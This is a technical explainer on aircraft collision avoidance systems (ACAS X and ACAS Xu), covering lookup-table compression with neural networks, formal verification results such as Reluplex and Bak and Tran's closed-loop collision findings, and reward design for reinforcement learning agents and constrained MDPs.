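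Whether the crew would then have seen the jet and turned away in time is a matter of judgement. Suchy also said that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued a resolution advisory, because both suppress them at low altitude. TCAS does so below 1,000 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alerts near airports and partly to avoid sending aircraft into the ground. Improving the table does not help at altitudes where the system suppresses advisories. Legislation drafted after the accident would require the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X, but it had not been enacted about a year after the collision.

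Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, also made flights near an airport for the FAA in 2026. Weitering's *Reliable Completes Detect-and-avoid Tests Near Airports* reports that the company staged encounters between its autonomous Cessna Caravan and other aircraft around Hollister Municipal Airport, to examine how ACAS X changes its behaviour between cruising flight and the area around an airport. Rorie and Smith describe such a change in the version of ACAS Xr for remotely piloted aircraft. Away from airports, the system is designed to keep intruders 4,000 feet away horizontally. Near an airport, that distance falls to 1,500 feet and the system advises no turns.

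The company said the flights confirmed the difference in behaviour. AVweb, another aviation news site, reports that the company passed the data to the committees that write the American standards. These accounts are based on statements by the company and its partners and contain no miss distances or alert counts. Although the Caravan can fly itself, the system's task was to alert a remote pilot and suggest manoeuvres, so a person still decided whether to avoid another aircraft.

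### When the model is wrong

An optimised policy can be very sensitive to the model behind it. In the two-step example with an alert cost of 0.01, the system waits because the chance of still being on a collision course at the last step is only 10%. At 11%, waiting would cost 0.0121 and alerting early would be better. If the true figure is 20% but the table was built on 10%, nothing in the table will reveal the error. The system will still wait, and the collision risk will be 0.02, ten times the risk that would remain after an early alert.

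The assumed pilot response time also affects the policy. In one of the 2012 illustrations, the best policy gives no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because the simplified model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond and any advisory would come too late. If the model allows for pilots who respond immediately, the policy alerts later into the encounter. The actual ACAS X model spreads the probability over many delays, so the policy does not depend on a single assumed response time.

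The designers left parallel approaches out of the model because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. ACAS X then issued over a third more advisories on them than TCAS did. The extra advisories were only a nuisance, and simulations revealed the problem. An omission that made intruders look more predictable than they are would lead to late advisories instead.

Testing on encounters from a different source gives some protection. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised their logic on a fairly simple model and evaluated it on a more detailed one, where it still had fewer NMACs and fewer alerts than TCAS. This is good evidence that the advantage does not depend on the first model's exact assumptions, but weaker evidence about future traffic, because radar data only describes aircraft that have already flown. For new types of aircraft, the design model and the test model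 may both rest on the same expert guesses, so the logic could perform very well in simulation even if those guesses are wrong.

Kuchar and Drumm's study of TCAS on Global Hawk, a large American military drone flown from the ground, shows how badly a frozen policy can perform when its assumptions don't hold. When response delays exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, the risk ratio rose sharply, and with long enough delays the drone was more likely to have an NMAC with TCAS than without it. Some reversals came so late that they steered the aircraft towards each other. An automatic response would remove most of this delay and make the ownship much easier to model than one with a human pilot, but the intruder would be no more predictable.

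Engineers can at least learn from errors after the system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and researchers compare these reports with radar tracks to find where the logic performs badly. After correcting the model, they can calculate a new table in minutes. But the new table is a new policy, so it has to go through the simulations and regulatory approval again before any aircraft can use it.

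## Neural networks for ACAS Xu: replacing the table and proving properties

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft, needs a much bigger table than the airliner version because it advises turns as well as climbs and descents. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table. A network fits easily into an aircraft's computer, but engineers cannot read off its advice for every state as they can from a table, so they have had to find other ways to show that it is safe.

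### Why the table is so large

The vertical versions of ACAS X reduce the horizontal motion to a single number, but a turn changes the distance, the bearing and the relative heading together, so the horizontal table needs a dimension for each. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a concept paper from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, gives the grid of the standard version:

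| Variable | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Horizontal distance to the intruder | 39 |
| Ownship speed | 12 |
| Intruder speed | 12 |
| Bearing of the intruder | 41 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 41 |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

Multiplying these gives 472,024,800 states. In each state the system can advise a strong turn (3 degrees per second) or a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to either side, or no turn, so the table holds 5 × 472,024,800 = 2,360,124,000 entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 9.4 gigabytes, not counting the vertical tables. That is about thirty times the size of the early airliner table.

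A cheap laptop could store the table, but certified aircraft computers are often old, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated that a policy must occupy less than about 120 megabytes to run on existing equipment. They worked with an earlier prototype, for which dynamic programming had produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Its developers had already shrunk the table by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the costs changed smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states and 600 million costs still needed over two gigabytes.

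### Training a network to imitate the table

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the previous layer's values using adjustable weights. Julian and colleagues built a network that takes the seven state variables as inputs and gives a score for each of the five advisories. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between these scores and the table's. Because the network learned from scores already in the table, its training required no exploration or NMACs.

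A network can match the table's scores closely and still give different advice. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a score of 1.00 and a strong left turn a score of 1.05, where lower is better. A network that gives 1.04 and 1.01 is wrong by only 0.04 on each, yet it recommends the strong turn. Training the network only to name the best advisory would avoid this, but ACAS X also needs the scores themselves, because it averages them over the intruder's possible positions. Julian and colleagues therefore added a heavier penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. With this change, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories in 90–94% of states, up from 72–74%. It disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states, or about 2.4 million grid points.

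The network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it reduced the probability of an NMAC from 1.55 to 1.27 in 10,000 and gave fewer alerts. However, each advisory took 50 times as long to compute as a table lookup, and a system that tracks up to 30 intruders may need hundreds of these calculations a second. The researchers therefore replaced the large network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Only one of them has to run for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

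The first set of small networks performed worse than the table. By then the researchers had also changed the table to stop it from withdrawing an alert and then repeating it. The figures below, from 10 million encounters, are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters | 1.472 | 1.846 | 1.451 |
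| Probability of an alert | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Probability of a reversal | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Probability of an alert that stops and restarts | 0.097 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

The researchers traced the extra NMACs and reversals to two causes. The first was a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This penalty started abruptly at the edge of a region, and a network reproduces such a jump badly because it is a continuous function. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. The second cause was the special training penalty, which had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest so much that the costs ACAS X adds during flight were too small to change the network's choice. The researchers therefore retrained the networks on the choices the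 table makes after those costs are added.

The network can outperform the table it copies because the horizontal table uses the nearest grid point, while the network varies smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC. But the final difference between them was 21 NMACs in 10 million encounters, too few to show that the networks are safer. The networks also reversed their advice more often.

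The table can also be shrunk without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes diagrams of yes-or-no tests in which repeated parts appear only once, and compares them with networks and full tables on embedded computers. If such diagrams are small and fast enough, an aircraft could use them instead of a network and avoid the network's verification problems.

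### Checking every input in a region

Simulation tests a finite number of encounters, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds. Formal verification can cover all of them. An engineer writes a property that consists of a region of inputs and a requirement on the output, such as "if the intruder is far above or below, never advise a strong turn". A program then searches the region for an input that breaks the requirement. It either finds one, which gives the engineer an example of the fault, or proves that the property holds for every input in the region.

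Nearly all the difficulty comes from the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If every unit were fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could solve quickly. But the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

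*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to fix a unit as on or off. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent. (The 2025 review cited earlier was led by a different Katz, Sydney Katz.)

Suppose a network has one input x and two units that calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. Reluplex can check whether the output can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero, then raises the network's output to 0.5 by picking one unit, here the first, and raising that unit's output to 0.5. The unit's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 too. The second unit now has an input of −0.5 and an output of zero, as the rule requires. All the constraints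 hold, so the output can be at least 0.5, and Reluplex has found an example, x = 0.5, without splitting the problem into cases.

In a bigger network, repairing one unit may break another. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into one version with the unit on and one with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If a unit's input must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the unit is on and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the others.

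Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 prototype networks. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of no turn stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: no turn is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
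| Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: advise no turn | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
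| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: continue it or advise no turn | 1 | False | 11 |
| Intruder nearby after a weak right turn: advise a strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Distant intruder after a strong left turn: advise no turn | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex could not determine whether the strong-turn property holds, because the property's region covers almost every position, heading and speed. The 35 failures in the second row came from a flaw in the property. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and this behavior is acceptable. The failure after a weak left turn was a real error, because the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

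These proofs also have a small gap. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and it monitors rounding errors but does not guarantee that they never affect a result.

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties, as 186 problems, and gives each program 116 seconds per problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses the same networks but calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of encountering an input for which a property fails. Both papers concern a network's output at a single moment.

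### Why correct advice does not establish safe flight

A proof about a network's outputs may reveal little about a flight, as the property about an approaching intruder close ahead shows. Reluplex proved that the network advises a turn for every input in the property's region, which covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and it needs 500 feet to avoid an NMAC, so the turn is useless. The outcome depends on the advice the network gave half a minute earlier and how the aircraft moved in response.

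A network can also be sensitive to small input changes and still prevent collisions, because a wrong advisory does no harm if the next one corrects it in time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues found that at two of five points they tested, a small change in the inputs, such as sensor noise might cause, could change the advisory. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) reports on a set of networks for small drones that had the same weakness, yet the aircraft never reached a collision state.

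Proving that flight is safe requires analysing the closed loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves for a second, and the network receives the new state. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated which advisories a network could give within each small region of states and which states the aircraft could reach next. They repeated the calculation until every possible encounter had ended. This showed that their horizontal and vertical networks, both inspired by ACAS X, were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe, but adding penalties during flight or lowering the penalty for alerting could restore the guarantee.

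This kind of calculation errs on the safe side by including some states that no aircraft could reach, so a collision it finds may not be real. The excess tends to grow with each step, which limits the analysis to small problems. Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions* describes a study in which the university's computer scientist Stanley Bak and others used two programs to prove ten encounter scenarios safe. The study used only five of the 45 networks and did not allow for uncertainty in heading or speed. Bak called the result both positive and negative.

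### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove all 45 networks safe over their whole operating range. To make the task as easy as they could for the system, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out every advisory exactly and immediately. If a system fails under these conditions, adding noise and delay is unlikely to make it safe.

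They made two changes to keep the problem manageable. First, they rounded the state before passing it to the network: positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network could then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the program could run it on each one instead of reasoning about its ReLUs. Second, they worked backwards from the collision, as dynamic programming does. For each small set of NMAC states, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier under each advisory and checked whether the network would have given that advisory there. If it traced a path back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it had found an encounter that the system fails to resolve.

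The program had 1,267,200 sets of NMAC states to check and usually found a failure in less than a minute. The NMACs still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding. In one, a fast intruder came into range of a slow ownship, which turned immediately but could not get out of the way. In another, the ownship was already moving clear of an overtaking intruder's path, and the network caused the NMAC by turning the ownship back into that path.

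In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just before the NMAC. The switch came as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

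One proof covers a whole range of speeds. It shows that the system is safe against every intruder in the operating range if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used finer rounding and took 32 minutes to cover 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise, and another NMAC occurs at 964 feet per second. The proof also applies only to a system that includes the rounding step, so an aircraft would need that step in its software to benefit from the guarantee, and its decisions would be slightly coarser.

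Random simulation would probably have missed the worst of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number that the networks' developers had used, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. A batch contained 17 NMACs on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, so simulation alone would have missed the case at 964 feet per second.

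These counts do not contradict the low NMAC probabilities that Julian and colleagues reported, because evenly spread encounters are not realistic traffic. A system may reduce the overall risk and still steer a few aircraft into collisions. An autonomous aircraft would follow such advice, even where a pilot aboard might have noticed that it was absurd.

### Newer analyses and the standardised system

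Later work has extended the closed-loop approach but kept its simplifications. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine a program that finds all the advisories a network may give with one that calculates the resulting aircraft positions, and they add noise to the intruder's measured position. Both aircraft still move in two dimensions at constant speed, and the intruder never reacts. The guarantee is probabilistic because part of the calculation relies on behaviour learned from simulated flights.

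For vertical manoeuvres, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether a network's advisories always fall within a set that earlier researchers had proved safe. Some networks passed for level flight. The analysis also found a case in which the network advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then a descent at that rate. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies a probabilistic approach to similar vertical networks, which it describes as "loosely modeled after" the ACAS X logic.

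*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward calculation from the starting states with backward calculation from the states of interest, for any system in which a network controls a moving object. It describes even the forward half as "quite challenging" when the object's motion is nonlinear, as a turning aircraft's is. Checking whole flights remains a research problem nine years after Reluplex, although checking single outputs takes minutes.

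None of these analyses directly establishes whether the standardised ACAS Xu is safe. Some used networks only inspired by ACAS X or loosely modelled on it, and the 45 networks that Bak and Tran examined come from an early prototype. The standardised system uses tables. Its grid extends to 185,318 feet, three times the range of those networks, so it could respond earlier to the fast intruder. It also averages over possible positions, adds costs during flight and can advise a climb or descent.

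Bak and Tran also didn't analyse the prototype's table, so their results don't show whether the networks introduced the dangerous turns or copied them. The results do show that good averages over millions of encounters were not enough evidence that these networks were safe. Anyone who wants to replace the standard tables with networks would have to repeat the closed-loop analysis on the new networks, preferably with an intruder that can turn.

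### ONERA's proposal to learn the policy directly

All the networks described so far copy a precomputed policy. Perotto suggests leaving out the table and training a network by deep reinforcement learning in a simulator. The agent could use exact distances and angles instead of grid values and learn to handle situations that the table doesn't cover.

One such situation is an encounter with several intruders. Describing a second intruder takes five more variables (distance, bearing, heading, speed and vertical time), which multiplies the number of states by 39 × 41 × 41 × 12 × 10, or nearly 7.9 million. The table would then need about 74 million gigabytes. ACAS X avoids this by assessing each intruder separately and combining the results. This can work well. When Julian and colleagues used their networks to steer ten simulated aircraft through the same airspace, none came within 5,500 feet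 of another. But separate assessments cannot account for how two intruders will move together, and avoiding one aircraft may create a conflict with the next.

The standard system also chooses horizontal and vertical advisories separately, then combines them. Perotto would let the agent choose a turn and a climb as a single manoeuvre, of any strength, and perhaps change speed too. The agent could receive extra information, such as the intruder's next waypoint, and learn to avoid terrain.

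The standard reward is +0.0001 for each step without an advisory, −0.009 for strengthening an advisory, −0.01 for reversing one and −1 for an NMAC. A 20-second turn loses 0.002 in reward, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the NMAC probability by more than one in 500. Perotto considers adding rewards for smooth flight and for staying on course, and a penalty that grows as the aircraft get closer. Each addition would change that threshold, so the designers would have to retune the rewards.

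The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It suggests adapting Bak and Tran's published simulator into a training environment. In their study the intruder always flew straight, so the simulator would need a realistic encounter model before anyone could trust the resulting policy.

Training in a simulator endangers nobody, so the loss of assurance concerns the frozen policy. Julian and colleagues could count where their network disagreed with the table at 120 million points. When Reluplex found an odd advisory after a weak left turn, the table showed that it was an error. Without a table, engineers would have no reference answer for most states. An unexpected advisory might be a clever solution, like the climbs through the intruder's altitude that surprised the designers of ACAS X, or it might result from a gap in the agent's training.

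Dynamic programming also calculates a cost for every state on the grid, however rare, and finds the best policy for the model. A deep reinforcement learning agent learns mainly from the states it visits, and nothing guarantees that its final policy is the best. Rare encounters, which matter most here, would contribute little to its training unless the designers included more of them.

Engineers could still measure the risk ratio in simulation and attempt a closed-loop proof, which needs a definition of an NMAC but no table. But Bak and Tran's method works only when a network has few inputs, because each input multiplies the number of rounded states. Adding intruders and continuous manoeuvres, the main attractions of Perotto's proposal, would make the method impractical. In encounters with a single intruder, engineers could at least compare the agent's advice with the existing ACAS Xu table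 and examine every disagreement, though they would have to decide case by case which was right.

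## The Cranfield agent: safety written into the reward

Two years before Perotto proposed training an agent directly in a simulator, researchers at Cranfield had done so on a much smaller problem. Christos Panoutsakopoulos, Burak Yuksek, Gokhan Inalhan and Antonios Tsourdos describe the work in *Towards safe deep reinforcement learning for autonomous airborne collision avoidance systems*. Their agent learned about safety only from its reward, with no table to copy. Its behaviour therefore depended on how they designed the reward.

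### Two aircraft in a plane

The simulated airspace is flat and contains two aircraft, both flying at 40 metres per second (about 78 knots). The ownship has to reach a waypoint without an NMAC, which counts as a collision here. The intruder flies in a straight line and never reacts, and the ownship's sensors are perfect. A hundred times a second, the agent picks a sideways acceleration of up to 4 g (four times the acceleration of gravity), which turns the ownship left or right.

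An episode ends with +1,000 points if the ownship reaches the waypoint and −1,000 if it collides. These rewards arrive only at the end, so they give an untrained agent little guidance about which of its thousands of earlier decisions mattered. The researchers therefore added a reward at every step, based on the ownship's position and motion relative to the waypoint and the intruder. This step reward is the product of several bounded terms.

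The advantage of multiplying the terms instead of adding them is that a high score on one makes up much less easily for a low score on another. Suppose one term measures progress towards the waypoint and another measures clearance from the intruder, both from 0 to 1. A step that scores 0.9 for progress and 0.1 for clearance has the same sum as a step that scores 0.5 for each, but its product is 0.09, compared with 0.25.

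The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a neural network policy in small steps. The agent flies for a while with its current policy, and a second network estimates the return to expect from each state. If an action turns out better than expected, its advantage A is positive and the algorithm makes that action more likely. If it turns out worse, A is negative and the action becomes less likely. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which also uses PPO, gives the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

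L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability exceeds 0.36. This stops one lucky encounter from changing the policy drastically in a single update, but it doesn't limit how dangerous a manoeuvre the agent can try.

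The researchers kept PPO's default settings. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, the defaults include ε = 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and an update every 2,048 steps. Training lasted 1,048,576 steps of 0.01 seconds, or 2 hours 55 minutes of simulated flight. If an episode takes 30 seconds, that is about 350 encounters.

The agent had some collisions during training but none in 1,000 test episodes, although it flew longer paths to the waypoint. The researchers concluded that it had mastered the safety aspect of the task with a reasonable loss of mission performance.

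### What a thousand safe episodes can show

A run without collisions does not mean that the collision probability is zero. Suppose the agent collides with probability p in each test episode, independently of the others. The chance of 1,000 episodes without a collision is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

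The Cranfield result is therefore compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in 330 encounters. Lowering that bound to one in a million would have required three million episodes without a collision. Simulations of that size are feasible, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory has a set of ten million encounters for this kind of test.

Whether a bound of 0.3% is good depends on how dangerous the encounters were. If every test episode would have ended in a collision without a manoeuvre, the risk ratio is at most 0.003, well below the 0.02 that Kuchar and Drumm found for TCAS. If only one in a hundred would have, the ratio could be as high as 0.3. The bound also covers only encounters like those in the test, in which the intruder never turned and the sensors made no errors.

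These conditions make the outcome of each encounter easy to predict. If r is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and v is its relative velocity, the aircraft will be closest after t = −(r·v)/|v|² seconds, at a distance of |r + vt|. A short program without learning could turn the ownship until this distance was large enough. The ACAS X designers needed a probabilistic model because real intruders do not hold their course so reliably.

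The ownship was also very agile. Its maximum turn rate was its sideways acceleration divided by its speed, or 39.2/40 = 0.98 radians per second, about 56 degrees per second. A strong turn in ACAS Xu is 3 degrees per second. An aircraft turning at that rate at 40 metres per second takes about 12 seconds to move 500 feet sideways. The Cranfield ownship could do it in 4.4 seconds by turning through 90 degrees and then flying straight.

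Few real aircraft could fly such a turn. To accelerate sideways at 4 g in level flight, an aircraft must bank at 76 degrees and its wings must produce lift equal to 4.1 times its weight. This doubles the stalling speed, so an aircraft that turns this hard at 40 metres per second must be able to fly straight and level at 20. An agent trained on such an agile aircraft may learn to turn late, and turning that late in an ordinary aircraft could cause a collision.

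### A penalty sets an exchange rate

The Cranfield team described its work as safe reinforcement learning, but the agent maximised ordinary expected return. As in the earlier head-on encounter, the size of the collision penalty determines how much other reward can offset a collision.

The terminal rewards show this most simply if we leave out discounting and the step rewards. Suppose a route either reaches the waypoint or ends in a collision, with collision probability p. Its expected reward is

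1,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − 2p)

Suppose the agent's only other choice is to keep clear of the intruder until time runs out. If running out of time gives a reward of 0, the agent chooses the risky route whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, the route ends in a collision two times in five but still has an expected reward of 200. If running out of time counts as a failure, with the same −1,000 reward as a collision, the agent chooses the risky route at any p below 1.

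An agent that can reach the waypoint safely has no reason to take that gamble, but a safe route usually loses some reward. A detour that loses 10 points in step rewards is worthwhile only if it lowers the collision probability by more than 10/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points. To reduce this threshold to one in a million, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty to about 10 million. A network has trouble learning from rewards on such different scales, because one collision outweighs everything else in its training data.

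Discounting also changes how the collision penalty weighs against the other rewards. The Cranfield agent would apply its discount factor of 0.99 a hundred times a second, so the penalty would shrink quickly as the collision moved further into the future. The table gives the present value of the −1,000 penalty for a collision at different times ahead.

| Time until collision | Discount of 0.99 per 0.01-second step | Discount of 0.99 per second |
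|---|---|---|
| 1 second | −366 | −990 |
| 4 seconds | −18 | −961 |
| 10 seconds | −0.04 | −904 |

By the time the discounted penalty is large, it is almost too late to act on it, even for an aircraft that can turn at 56 degrees per second. Discounting shrinks the reward for reaching the waypoint in the same way. The step rewards must therefore provide most of the incentive to turn early. A constant reward of 1 per step, for example, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the step reward can reach 1, this total is worth more than avoiding the collision penalty until 2.3 seconds before impact.

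The team thus expresses its safety requirement mainly through the shape of the step terms, and nobody can work out from the figure of −1,000 what collision risk the agent will accept. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 per step, equivalent to 0.99 per second, would make the terminal rewards matter again. But a constant step reward of 1 would then total 10,000, ten times the reward for arriving, and the agent might collect more reward by circling for ever.

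### Lincoln Laboratory's search for better rewards

ACAS X has the same kind of exchange rate in its cost table, and its designers spent 15 months tuning it. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Cone, Owen and colleagues tried to automate this tuning for a learned agent in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). Their study is a harder test than Cranfield's because it uses realistic encounters and compares the agent with ACAS Xu.

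The agent used deep Q-learning to choose among nine manoeuvres, each combining a climb, a descent or neither with a left turn, a right turn or neither. An earlier version performed worse than ACAS Xu, partly because its designers had not properly optimised the rewards.

Cone and colleagues fixed the NMAC penalty at −1 and searched for the best values of three smaller penalties: for each step of an alert, for reversing a manoeuvre and for ending an alert. The penalty for ending an alert stops the agent from avoiding the reversal penalty by pausing for one step and then manoeuvring the other way.

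Each training run took six hours, so Cone and colleagues used a surrogate optimiser, a program that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next set of penalties to try. Katz and colleagues recommend the same technique for tuning ACAS X. For each set of penalties, Cone's team trained three networks from different random starting points and tested each in 50,000 encounters. Only 544 of the first 50,000 encounters in the laboratory's set would have led to an NMAC, so the team selected a sample in which half would.

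The researchers scored each network by comparing its rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals with those of ACAS Xu. They gave NMACs a weight of only 0.05, alerts 0.80 and reversals 0.15, because many of the agents had learned to prevent NMACs by alerting in nearly every encounter. They tried 147 sets of penalties, some of them picked by hand, and got the following result.

| | Untuned agent | Tuned agent | ACAS Xu |
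|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an NMAC | 1 | 1 | – |
| Penalty for each step of an alert | 0.01 | 0.0007 | – |
| Penalty for a reversal | 0.05 | 0.0869 | – |
| Penalty for ending an alert | 0.05 | 0.013 | – |
| Probability of an NMAC | 0.0062 | 0.0024 | 0.00098 |
| Probability of an alert | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| Probability of a reversal | 0.0187 | 0.0047 | 0.0029 |

Tuning reduced the NMAC rate by 61% and the reversal rate by 75%. The exchange rate helps explain why. Without discounting, the untuned agent receives a penalty of 20 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.25 for an alert of 20 steps, so the alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the NMAC probability by more than 25 percentage points. For the tuned agent, the threshold is 2.7 points. The laboratory probably did not intend a threshold of 25 points, which is easy to overlook because the individual penalties seem small.

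The tuned agent still had 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu, and it alerted slightly more often. It also sometimes ordered a turn and a descent together when the intruder was 10,000 feet away, although the researchers would have preferred a single manoeuvre first. ACAS Xu, whose policy was calculated by dynamic programming, did better on all three measures.

The three networks trained with the same set of penalties could also behave very differently from one another. With one set, they alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. With another, one network alerted in 42% and the other two in over 99%. The researchers rejected these sets and chose one whose three networks alerted in 19%, 22% and 27%. A good test result for one network therefore does not establish that the reward is well designed. Likewise, the Cranfield agent's 1,000 episodes cannot show what another training run with the same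 reward would produce.

### From a penalty to a limit

A constrained MDP lets the designer state the acceptable collision rate directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits the framework to Altman, who introduced it in 1999. To recast the Cranfield task in this form, we keep the rewards for reaching the waypoint and flying efficiently, remove the −1,000, and count collisions separately with a cost c that is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to find the policy π that achieves

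maximum J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected total cost. A collision ends the episode, so the total cost is either 0 or 1 and J_C is the probability of a collision per encounter. The designer chooses the limit d, for example one in ten thousand.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cost limit can change which policy is chosen. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first, but a cost limit of 8 allows only the second. In the Cranfield task, a route with a collision probability of 0.4 would exceed any sensible limit, however high its reward.

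The most common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines return and cost using a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The agent changes its policy to increase L. After each batch of encounters, the algorithm also adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d) )

Here η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. Suppose the limit is 0.01, η is 5,000 and λ is 1,000. If the agent collides in 5% of encounters, λ rises by 5,000 × 0.04 = 200, to 1,200. If the collision rate then falls to 0.2%, λ falls by 40. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving, describes the solution as a saddle point, where changing the policy cannot raise L and changing λ cannot lower it.

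The multiplier, λ, is a collision penalty that the algorithm adjusts during a single training run. Cone and colleagues, by contrast, trained over 400 networks to find three good penalties. But at the saddle point, the policy is also optimal for a fixed penalty equal to λ. If the Cranfield team had chosen that penalty, ordinary PPO would have had the same policy as its target. The Lagrangian method therefore finds the right penalty for a given limit, but the agent still trades collisions against reward.

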